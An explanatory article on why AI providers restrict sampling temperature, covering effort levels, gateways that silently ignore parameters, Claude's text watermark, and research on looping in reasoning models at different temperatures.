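Instructions can do part of what a low temperature did. Suppose a program sorts customer messages into two categories, and for some message the model gives the right category a probability of 90 per cent. Two runs at T = 1 would disagree 18 per cent of the time. If a clearer definition of the categories raised that probability to 99.9 per cent, the runs would disagree only 0.2 per cent of the time, and the answer would be right more often. Lowering the temperature would also have made the runs agree, but on the wrong category whenever the model gave it the higher probability. Anthropic's and Google's advice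 is good for this kind of work.

It works less well when the operator can't make one answer clearly better than the others. If a message is borderline, no honest definition will move the model far from 50 per cent, and repeated runs will disagree about half the time. Greedy decoding would have given nearly the same answer each time. Operators who raised the temperature to get variety lose that option too, although they can ask for ten different suggestions in a single request.

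The new control is effort, which sets how much the model reasons before and during its answer. Anthropic introduced a test version with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and from Opus 4.6 effort replaced the earlier reasoning-token budget. Anthropic added an "extra high" level with Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now has five levels from low to max. Google's equivalent, the thinking level, also replaced a token budget. It defaults to medium on Gemini 3.6 Flash and to minimal on 3.5 Flash-Lite.

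Setting effort to low shortens a model's chain of reasoning but doesn't change how randomly the sampler picks each token, which is what temperature controls. Like temperature values, effort levels don't carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic warns that it recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so a given level no longer produces the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and its default is medium rather than high. Anthropic tells operators to repeat their tests at several levels when they change models, which was also good advice for temperature.

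### How intermediaries hide the change

Anthropic's API rejects requests that set a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. The same requests succeed through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, which silently ignores the parameter, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for that model.

OpenRouter does this because its customers switch between models by changing one line of code, and a temperature that works on one model would otherwise break the program on the next. Its guide documents the behavior. But a researcher who misses the guide, tests Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter and publishes the results as "temperature 0" has reported a setting that the model never ran at, as nearly happened in the economics exam.

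In its original guide, OpenRouter listed its general reasoning-effort setting as accepted but ignored on Opus 4.7, and told operators to use the verbosity setting instead. In June 2026, OpenRouter revised the guide and began passing reasoning effort on to Anthropic. For the first two months, someone could have set both temperature and reasoning effort and received a normal answer, even though neither setting took effect.

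Operators can test whether a service applies their temperature setting without relying on its documentation. They can send the same open-ended request, such as one for a boat name, twenty times at temperature 0. If the service applies the setting, the answers should be nearly identical. If it samples at 1 instead, and the model has two equally likely first words, the chance that all twenty answers start with the same word is about two in a million.

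Libraries for calling several providers have had to adapt too. TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers, used to let a program set temperature, top-p and the maximum length in one place for every provider. It now puts them in a separate group of settings for each provider, under that provider's own names. Temperature had stopped meaning the same thing across providers even before some of them removed it, so a shared setting was misleading.

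### Developers' objections

Most complaints about Opus 4.7 concern broken programs. AI Beat (2026), a technology site, pointed out that a lot of production code, including internal tools, tests and creative-writing systems, has a temperature written into it, either 0 for repeatable output or 1.0 for varied output. Every call that set the temperature to 0 failed on the new model. Deleting the parameter is easy, but AI Beat objected that rewriting prompts to recover the old behaviour is much more work.

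A developer in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* complained instead that the change "deserved a deprecation window", meaning a period in which the old parameters still worked but produced a warning. Anthropic could reply that nobody had to move on release day, since Opus 4.6 remained available. Still, Google's two-step removal is gentler because it gives developers time to clean up their code, although in the meantime a program can run for months with a setting that does nothing.

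The same developer asked how to replace a temperature of 0 for what the post called "deterministic-ish" output. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small rounding differences on a provider's servers can still change which of two nearly equal logits is higher, and everything after that token may then differ. Operators therefore lost a setting that made output much more repeatable, though not guaranteed to be identical. Instructions and effort levels don't provide that repeatability, and people who write automated tests or run experiments have the strongest case for wanting the setting back.

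### Stated reasons and attributed reasons

The providers have said little about why they restrict the sampler, and other people have filled the gap.

The companies' own statements best support quality as the reason for the restrictions. Google said its advice on Gemini 3 was meant to avoid looping and worse performance, and Anthropic said its 2025 change to top-p led to better answers and fewer tool errors. Quality is also consistent with the rules that apply only during reasoning. It explains the later rules less well, because Opus 4.7 rejects a custom temperature even when thinking is off, and models without reasoning had worked at a range of temperatures for years. Neither Anthropic nor Google gave a reason when it extended the restriction to every request.

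AI Beat explains the removal by attributing to Anthropic the view that sampling parameters were a poor abstraction for controlling behaviour and that prompting is more reliable. That is a plausible reading of the migration guides, but the guides include only the point about prompting, as an instruction to use it.

A related explanation is that fewer options make a service easier to support. Each parameter multiplies the number of configurations that a provider has to test, and customers who choose a bad one tend to blame the model. Other removals from the same period support this explanation. Besides the sampling parameters, Anthropic lists four settings that cause errors on Sonnet 5.5: a budget for thinking tokens, a prefill (an opening that the operator writes for the model's answer), a requirement that the model call a tool, and the old way of switching thinking off. Google dropped prefills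 in the same update as temperature, and Gemini 3 models don't support requests for several candidate answers at once. Since both companies removed several controls over generation along with temperature, it is less likely that either acted on a finding specific to temperature, such as a mismatch with the settings used in training.

Some people suspect that the companies want to make their models harder to copy. Competitors can train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, and providers openly take steps against it. Anthropic now returns a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, partly, it says, to prevent misuse. From June 2026, it also blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 under its terms against reverse engineering and duplicating outputs.

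There is little reason to think Anthropic's rule on temperature is meant to prevent copying, since Anthropic states that purpose when it acts against copying elsewhere. Raising the temperature could help a copier by making rare tokens more likely. If a token has a probability of one in 10,000 at T = 1 and its only real rival has the rest, a temperature of 2 lifts the token to about 1 per cent, so a copier could measure how the model ranks rare choices with far fewer samples. But Claude's API only ever accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, and lowering the temperature makes rare tokens even rarer. A copier who simply wants good training examples can use the default setting, which every provider still offers. Preventing copying is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's rule, because GPT-5.2 returns log-probabilities directly at effort "none", and those reveal far more about a model's preferences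 than any temperature does.

### A watermark in the random draw

A fixed sampler is useful to Anthropic for its watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather, where a random number normally determines the choice between "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead, and the result still looks random.

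Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024 that picks each token by a knockout tournament. In the simplest version, the sampler draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that only the key holder can reproduce. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the sampler picks at random if they tie. Over many contexts, the scores favour no particular token, so each one keeps its original probability on average. But the winners have a score of 1 more than half the time, and the key holder looks for this pattern to detect the watermark.

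If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, because it fails only when both scores are 0. If the sampler draws the same token twice, the winner has a score of 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. The expected share of ones is therefore

$$\frac12 + \frac14\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

where the bracket is the chance that the two candidates differ. For a text in which every step has the logits 2, 1 and 0, temperature has a large effect on how much text the key holder needs. The last column gives the length at which the expected excess of ones reaches five standard deviations of chance variation.

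| Setting | Chance that candidates differ | Share of ones | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0.50 | No length is enough |
| T = 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | About 1,050 |
| T = 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | About 420 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | About 300 |

The published method runs many rounds for each token to get more evidence from the same text, but extra rounds don't help if all the candidates are identical. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, explains that a watermark can use only the freedom the model already has in choosing tokens. This is also why Anthropic expects a weaker mark in code and factual statements, where there is often only one right token. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that public-relations staff who have Claude tidy up their press releases might leave an AI watermark in them.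 Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few words chosen by Claude for the watermark to be detected.

The watermark and the temperature setting both belong to the sampler, but temperature changes the probability of each token, while this kind of watermark leaves it the same on average. A developer can therefore add the watermark and still serve the model as it was trained. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users, and according to Anthropic, the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

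Operators' settings can interfere with the mark, however. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that three older models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, now carried it. Anthropic warned that custom settings may remove the mark, but only for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 doesn't need the warning because it rejects those settings. Anthropic doesn't explain why custom settings may remove the mark. Setting the temperature to 0 would be enough to remove it mathematically, but a small change to top-p should hardly weaken it, so Anthropic's software may send requests with custom settings through an ordinary, unmarked sampler.

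A fixed sampler is therefore useful for watermarking, which Anthropic says it added to comply with the EU AI Act. The Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU from that date carry the mark from the start, while older ones have a transition period. If Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 accepted a custom temperature and this removed the mark, any operator could disable a legal safeguard with one line of code.

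The dates rule out watermarking as an explanation for most of the earlier restrictions. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature almost two years before the EU rule took effect, and Anthropic barred custom temperatures during thinking about a year and a half before. Both companies still accepted custom temperatures for text written without reasoning, which the law covers equally. Opus 4.7 is less clear. It rejected custom values for more than six months before it carried a watermark, so the watermark didn't technically require the restriction when Anthropic introduced it. But Anthropic would have known in April that the deadline was coming, and may have restricted the parameters in preparation. Google may also have been preparing when its API began ignoring the parameters a few weeks before the deadline. For models launched since August, watermarking is a sufficient reason to keep the sampler fixed,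 even if Anthropic and Google first fixed it for other reasons.

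## What happens when reasoning models run at other settings

Developers' clearest stated reason for fixing the sampler is output quality, which anyone can test on a model that still accepts other settings. Their warnings tend to conflate three claims: that greedy decoding harms reasoning models, that small departures from the recommended temperature also do, and that the recommended value is the best one. There is good evidence that greedy decoding harms small open-weight models, much weaker evidence that small departures do harm, and hardly any that the recommended value is best.

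Looping is the main failure that developers warn about at low temperatures, and simple arithmetic shows why temperature matters so much for it.

### How a low temperature keeps a model in a loop

Suppose a model is repeating a passage, and at one token in each cycle it either continues the loop or leaves it. If it leaves with probability 0.1 at T = 1, the odds against leaving are 9 to 1. At T = 0.6, they rise to 9 to the power 1/0.6, or about 39 to 1. The expected number of cycles is 1 divided by the probability of leaving, so it rises from 10 to about 40.

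| Setting | Chance of leaving in each cycle | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 | 0.19 | 5 |
| T = 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| T = 0.6 | 0.025 | 40 |
| T = 0.3 | 0.0007 | About 1,500 |
| Greedy | 0 | No end |

If each cycle is 100 tokens long, the loop lasts about 1,000 tokens at T = 1 and 4,000 at T = 0.6. Both fit within the 30,000 or so tokens that researchers usually allow for an answer. At T = 0.3 the loop would last about 150,000 tokens, several times that limit. A low temperature can therefore be nearly as bad as greedy decoding even when it is well above zero.

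If a model in a loop has only two tokens to choose from, its probability of leaving the loop at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)), where Δ is how far the logit of the token that continues the loop exceeds the logit of the other token. For large Δ this is close to exp(−Δ/T), which physicists use to describe a particle escaping from a well through thermal noise. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that escapes from loops in the older, small GPT-2 and Pythia models follow this law. The law also implies that a longer text can escape at a lower temperature, because the model has more chances to leave. With N chances, it will probably get out once T reaches about Δ/ln N. For a Δ of 7, that is 1.5 with a hundred chances and 0.76 with ten thousand.

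Real loops are harder to leave than this because the gap grows as the model repeats itself, though in Farid's measurements it eventually levelled off. Suppose the chance of leaving at T = 1 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. The expected wait is then 100 cycles at T = 1 but about 2,100 at T = 0.6, so the lower temperature now makes the wait 21 times as long, up from 4 times. A sampler that prevents loops from starting is therefore more useful than one that escapes from them. Farid tried several controllers on GPT-2, including one that raised the temperature when a loop began and one that rolled the text back to where the loop started. They removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

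### Why reasoning models start to loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of looping and temperature, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with 20 answers per problem at each temperature. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens or words at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

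| Model | How it relates to the others | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
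| QwQ-32B | Teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Distilled from an OpenAI model | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, with some reinforcement learning | 45% |

At temperature 0, the 20 answers to a problem are mostly near-copies of each other, so each percentage effectively reflects about 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent answers. The gap between 30 per cent and 4 per cent is still far too large to be chance. QwQ-32B looped surprisingly rarely on this exam, given that Qwen warns of endless repetitions under greedy decoding in the model's card. The warning may apply to other tasks or to rarer cases.

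Pipis and colleagues attribute looping mainly to errors in learning, because OpenThinker3 loops more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher does. The researchers also trained small models on an artificial task to show two ways in which such errors cause loops.

Greedy decoding can make a model repeat a useless step when that step is easier to learn than the useful one. In one example, a model has to find a path through a graph in which five routes leave a central node and only one leads to the goal. The training examples take the right step 70 per cent of the time and go back to the start 30 per cent of the time. The model easily learns to go back, but if it can't tell which of the five routes is right, it splits the 70 per cent evenly and gives each route 14 per cent. Going back, at 30 per cent, is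 then the single most likely step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time, even though the model gives a total of 70 per cent to moving forward.

With those probabilities, the model goes back more often as the temperature falls, from 30 per cent of the time at T = 1 to 42 per cent at T = 0.6 and 72 per cent at T = 0.3. In a real solution, the easy step might be restating the problem or rechecking a fact, and the hard one might be the next idea in the proof. Pipis and colleagues call the tendency to take the easy step risk aversion.

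The other cause does not require a hard step. Here the training examples contain random choices among the five routes, with a return to try again when a route fails. The trained model gives each route close to the correct probability of 20 per cent, but its small errors persist, so a route it slightly prefers on one visit to the central node tends to stay its favourite on the next. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, so the model keeps taking the same wrong route. Copying its own earlier choice does not fully explain this persistence, because the model's second-favourite route, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60 per cent of the time.

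Whether a higher temperature cures looping or only hides it depends on which of the two causes produced it. When the errors were small, sampling nearly cured it. Greedy decoding solved 44 per cent of the graphs, while every positive temperature tested solved about 99 per cent, with answers about as long as a perfect model's. When the useful step was hard to learn, sampling mostly hid the fault. In a version of the task where the training walks also explored wrong routes, the model at T = 1 solved 72 per cent of the graphs, with answers 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect model, which would have solved nearly all of them.

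Real models seem to have both problems. Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer to one AIME problem just before its final loop, sampled 50 continuations from the model and 50 from its teacher, and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained a useful insight. At T = 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32, so the higher temperature helped the student a good deal but still left it far behind. The test used only one problem and an AI judge, but the result fits the wider pattern in which the student models almost stop looping at high temperatures but still write longer answers than their teacher.

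These experiments provide little evidence on whether a model has to run at its training temperature. Most of the models that looped most are distilled models, which have no rollout temperature of their own, and adding reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning hardly changed how often it looped. A developer can therefore be right to warn against greedy decoding for reasons unrelated to the sampler used in training.

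### Loops at ordinary settings

A higher temperature doesn't always prevent loops. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They ran hosted models at default settings and open-weight models at a setting they call balanced. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B looped on about 30 per cent of the tasks, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 62 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with thinking on, looped on about 5 per cent. On AIME 2025, most of the same models looped rarely or never.

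Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements. Digit loops are about as common in models without reasoning training as in reasoning models, and they persist even at T = 1.0. Statement loops, in which the model keeps returning to the same argument, are much more common in reasoning models. The model starts restating the same idea in different words before it repeats any sentence exactly, which is one reason a penalty on repeated words takes effect too late.

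The length of the reasoning probably also matters. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-0.8B is more prone to loops in thinking mode than other Qwen3.5 models. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) ran it on four easy prompts at T = 0.6, with thinking accidentally off, and none of the 256 answers reached the length limit. Easy prompts would produce few loops anyway, but the result agrees with the finding by Pipis and colleagues that the ordinary versions of the Qwen and Phi-4 models barely loop while the reasoning versions loop heavily.

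### Greedy decoding

Looping is harmful to the extent that it reduces accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it avoided greedy evaluation because of repetition and unstable scores, but it did not publish the greedy scores. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* reports greedy scores for models compressed to two bits per weight. Moving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent and cut the share of looping answers from 28.8 to 18.0 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way stayed at 16 to 17 per cent accuracy and looped almost every time at both settings. So a better temperature can help a compressed model that is close to failing, but not one that compression has already broken.

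On any single question, greedy decoding is either always right or always wrong. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models, including Qwen3-8B and the open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate only fell as the temperature rose, and if it was wrong, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell.

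Greedy decoding is therefore the best possible setting for some questions and the worst for others. Its effect on a whole benchmark depends on the mix of questions, which helps explain why some tests find no harm. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 67 per cent on math problems with greedy decoding and 60 per cent at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. But the test used 60 problems, so the greedy score has a standard error of about 6 points, and Llama 3.1 8B isn't a reasoning model.

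Tests of hosted models also find little harm from running at other settings. Google's warning about Gemini 3 covers every temperature below 1.0, so it should apply most strongly at 0.

*StepBench* (2026), a benchmark on everyday procedures, ran Gemini 3 Flash at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the headline scores differed by at most 1.5 points. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested several models as agents that act in steps, running each of 20 questions five times.

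| Test | Model | Score at T = 0 | Score at a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StepBench*, complete plans | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 83.0 at T = 1 |
| *StepBench*, exact order of steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 59.4 at T = 1 |
| *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* | Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 75 at T = 0.7 |
| *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 85 at T = 0.7 |
| *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* | GPT-5 | 85 | 87 at T = 0.7 |

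Some of these rows may not show the effect of temperature. OpenAI's API rejects a custom temperature for GPT-5, and the model produced about as many different action sequences at T = 0 (1.4 on average) as at T = 0.7 (1.6), so all of its runs may have used the same sampler. More than 99 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's runs at T = 0.7 were identical until the experimenters also set top-p to 0.95, and they concluded that the endpoint didn't fully apply the temperature setting when it was used alone. A researcher who hadn't counted the different sequences would have wrongly reported that Gemini gives the same answers at 0 and 0.7.

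Some of the damage also doesn't show up in the headline scores. On the step-ordering task in *StepBench*, the benchmark's software couldn't parse 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers at T = 0, compared with 57 at T = 1. These could be answers cut off in the middle of a loop or finished answers in the wrong format, so the count alone doesn't show that the model looped.

None of these hosted tests uses long competition mathematics, where Google expects the most trouble and where the open-weight models looped most, so the results narrow the warning but don't refute it. Greedy decoding clearly harms small and distilled reasoning models on hard problems. It has not been shown to lower the accuracy of the leading hosted models by much on the tasks tested so far.

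### Moderate changes

A change in temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, or from 1.0 to 0.7, is harder to study because its effect is small compared with the noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, at every temperature from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Average accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent across temperatures, and the higher temperatures gave the best peak scores. But runs that differed only in their random seed also varied by 5 to 15 points, and moving one model to another computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 per cent.

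Part of the variation in scores between temperatures must be the same noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and each result is an average over ten runs. If a model had a 30 per cent chance on every problem, the average would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The best and worst of eleven such averages would differ by about 8 points even if temperature had no effect. The temperatures tested also include T = 0, where these models loop the most. The study is strong evidence that researchers must fix and report the temperature, but much weaker evidence that changing it from 0.6 to 0.8 matters.

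Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They drew 1,024 answers per question, which reduces the sampling error on a 30-problem exam to below 0.3 points. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. This is the best evidence that moderate changes are harmless. A large reservation is that the paper mentions thinking mode only for a separate comparison with POLARIS-4B, and the answers in the main experiment appear to be fairly short. Short answers give the sampler fewer chances to cause a loop or an error the model doesn't recover from.

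Moderate changes to sampling settings seem to have only a small effect on long reasoning. The starting model of AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, for example, scored 3 points lower on AIME 2025 at T = 1.0 than at T = 0.6. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that Qwen3.8-27B in thinking mode solved 61 to 64 per cent of a set of programming problems at all temperatures up to 1, with every truncation rule they used.

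*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested chatbots, including Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about relative motion at a temperature of 0.7. Google then published its advice to keep Gemini 3 at 1.0, so the experimenters repeated the test on Flash at that setting, with 30 answers per question. The gap between Flash and Pro narrowed but remained, and the three questions that had been hard stayed hard. They couldn't make the same comparison for Pro because Google had withdrawn the original model. The repeat used its successor, so both the model and the temperature changed.

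There is some evidence from long mathematical reasoning that small departures from the developer's settings are harmful, since a change of 0.4 lowered one model's score by about 3 points, but there is little evidence from other tasks. A loss of that size would matter to a company comparing itself with its rivals on a benchmark, but many operators would accept it in exchange for something else they need, such as more repeatable output.

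### Temperatures above 1

Raising the temperature above 1 can do much more harm than lowering it moderately, and how much depends on the truncation rule. Roush and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models on ten benchmarks, at temperatures that went above 2. On the programming problems where every rule had done equally well up to T = 1, Qwen3.8-27B fell to 51 per cent at T = 1.3 with top-p 0.95, but stayed at 63 per cent with four other rules.

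Coding agents failed more completely. These models try to fix a fault in a real software project by issuing tens or hundreds of commands, and one malformed command can end the attempt. The table shows the share of 50 faults that Qwen3.5-9B repaired. Top-nσ, a newer truncation rule, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

| Truncation rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
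|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ, with n = 1 | 52% | 52% |

With only 50 faults, the differences in the T = 1 column could easily be chance. The collapse of top-p is unlikely to be chance, because top-p failed to repair every fault that only one of the two rules repaired.

Top-p fails because the software in these tests applies temperature before truncation. In the earlier example with one sensible token and 100,000 absurd ones, the absurd tokens share 0.6 per cent of the probability at T = 1.2, so the sensible token alone passes the 95 per cent mark and top-p removes all the others. At T = 1.5, the absurd tokens share 14 per cent, and top-p has to keep about 64,000 of them to reach 95 per cent. Min-p would still remove them all, because each is less than a hundred-thousandth as likely as the top token.

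Roush and colleagues measured the same jump in real text. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the median number of tokens that top-p kept rose from 2 to about 90,000, while the median for min-p rose from 1 to 14. Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps, because it divides both the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor. When Roush and colleagues filtered the tokens before applying temperature, min-p and two other rules stopped collapsing. llama.cpp uses this order by default, which makes Unsloth's untested suggestion for QwQ-32B, a temperature of 1.5 with min-p at 0.1, look more reasonable.

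Top-nσ partly explains the good results at high temperatures. It usually keeps only one token, and temperature can't change a choice with one option. At T = 2, a model using top-nσ is therefore close to greedy at most steps and random at a few. Its policy at those few steps is still far from anything a developer is likely to have used in training, yet the agents repaired about as many faults as before. This counts against the idea that a reasoning model breaks down whenever its sampler differs from the one it was trained with. In the runs where these models did break down, the cause was a large number of very unlikely tokens.

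Some recommended settings leave less room to raise the temperature than others. Raising it by 0.3 from a recommended 0.6 gives 0.9, which is still in the range where most tests find little change. The same increase from a recommended 1.0, with top-p at 0.95, gives 1.3, where Qwen3.8-27B lost more than 10 points. Preventing this kind of failure is a good reason for a provider to set a maximum temperature, but not to reject 0.8.

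### Users' reports

Reports from users are weaker evidence, and they are mixed. Some describe Gemini 3 models looping, in some cases at the default temperature, while some programmers prefer the same models at low temperatures. In one user's coding test of 231 runs, temperatures below 0.5 gave better results. Other users report that Qwen3.6 looped at every setting they tried.

A user's report of a loop doesn't establish how often loops occur unless the user also counts the runs that finished normally, and it doesn't show that another temperature would have done better on the same prompt. Reports of loops at default settings are still believable, because Duan and colleagues produced such loops in hosted models under controlled conditions. A programmer may be right to prefer a low temperature for their own work, but knowing which setting is on can bias their judgment. If the 231 runs were split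 equally among five temperatures, each had about 46, and a success rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Loops at every temperature suggest another cause, such as heavy compression or an extra penalty in the sampler, as with QwQ-32B.

### Is the recommended value the best one?

Showing that a developer's value is the best requires comparing it with close alternatives, which takes many samples. If a model solves about half its problems, detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between two temperatures takes roughly 200 answers at each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 20,000. Most published comparisons have enough samples to identify a setting that performs very badly, but far too few to choose between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7.

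Farid reports that Qwen3-0.6B was most accurate on grade-school word problems at a temperature of 0.6, the value Qwen recommends. At lower temperatures, the model kept rethinking the same step until it ran out of tokens. But the result covers one very small model with a fixed token limit, and a higher limit might have improved accuracy at low temperatures. The starting model for AceReason-Nemotron also did best at 0.6, though its developers tried only three temperatures.

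The larger studies suggest that no single temperature is best in general. Wu and colleagues found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures. When they counted a problem as solved if any answer at any temperature was right, their four models scored an average of 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 answers at 0.6 alone. Sampling at all the temperatures also produced about twelve times as many answers, which would help by itself. To check whether the larger number of answers explained the gain, they drew 13,312 answers from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature on AIME 2025, and the model solved no additional problems.

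Some of their individual examples are less convincing. On one problem, the model gave 2 correct answers out of 1,024 at T = 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rate were the same at both temperatures, the model would still give no correct answers at 0.9 about one time in seven. With 30 problems and a dozen temperatures, a few such cases will appear by chance.

Orly and colleagues also found that the best temperature differs between questions, but that mixing temperatures brings only a modest gain. The best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. Extra attempts make up for a poor choice of temperature. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a question on each attempt at the best temperature and a 5 per cent chance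 at another, 44 attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of solving the question at the better temperature and a 90 per cent chance at the worse one.

The best setting in those experiments depended more on the number of attempts than on how hard each question was. Only the operator knows how many attempts a program will make and whether anything will check them. A developer who publishes one temperature has to make an assumption about both, usually that there will be a single, unchecked attempt. For that use, 0.6 and 1.0 both look safe for the models tested. No developer's recommendation in these studies was tuned for an operator who draws a hundred answers and runs each against a set of tests.

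## Systems that move the sampler into the model, or training into the sampler

If different questions call for different temperatures, a network could learn to choose the temperature. At each step, a language model computes the vector h that its last layer turns into logits, and a small added network can compute a temperature from the same vector. The sampler's settings then become outputs of the model. Other researchers have instead built a sampler that gives a base model (one that has only learned to predict existing text) some of the accuracy that developers usually get from reinforcement learning.

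### Learning to pick from a list of temperatures

Earlier methods adjusted the temperature by rule. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes one, called EDT, that computes the temperature from the entropy of the next-token distribution. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to choose the temperature. They attached three small layers to Llama 3 8B, froze the model's weights, and gave the new layers six temperatures to choose from, ranging from 0 to 1.0. One version chooses a temperature once per response, after processing the prompt, and the other chooses one before every token.

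Nobody can label the right temperature for a token, so the training compares whole answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, drawing its temperatures from the added layers' current probabilities. A checker or a reward model identifies the best and the worst answer. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(\tau^{c}) - \beta \log P(\tau^{r})\big)$$

where τ^c and τ^r are the temperatures behind the best and worst answers, σ is the logistic function and β controls the strength of the preference. The temperatures that led to good answers become more likely, much as good tokens do in reinforcement learning.

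After training on math problems, story prompts and general requests, the per-response version picked low temperatures for math and high ones for stories. On general requests, its answers won 51 to 55 per cent of comparisons against each fixed temperature. The per-token version could also vary the temperature within a text. When every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", its temperature averaged 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

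The method showed almost no benefit on math alone. On GSM8K, the per-response version scored 81.6 per cent, the same as greedy decoding, and the per-token version scored 80.5. With a majority vote over eight answers, the per-token version reached 87.95 per cent, compared with 87.46 for the best fixed temperature, a difference of about six problems out of 1,319. The method is useful mainly to an operator who receives many kinds of request and can't set a temperature for each.

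### AutoDeco

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, extended the idea to top-p. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks as output heads. One computes a temperature from h, and the other computes a top-p value from h and that temperature. The heads compute new values for each token, and the model divides its logits by the temperature and truncates at the top-p value. This adds about 1.7 per cent to the generation time.

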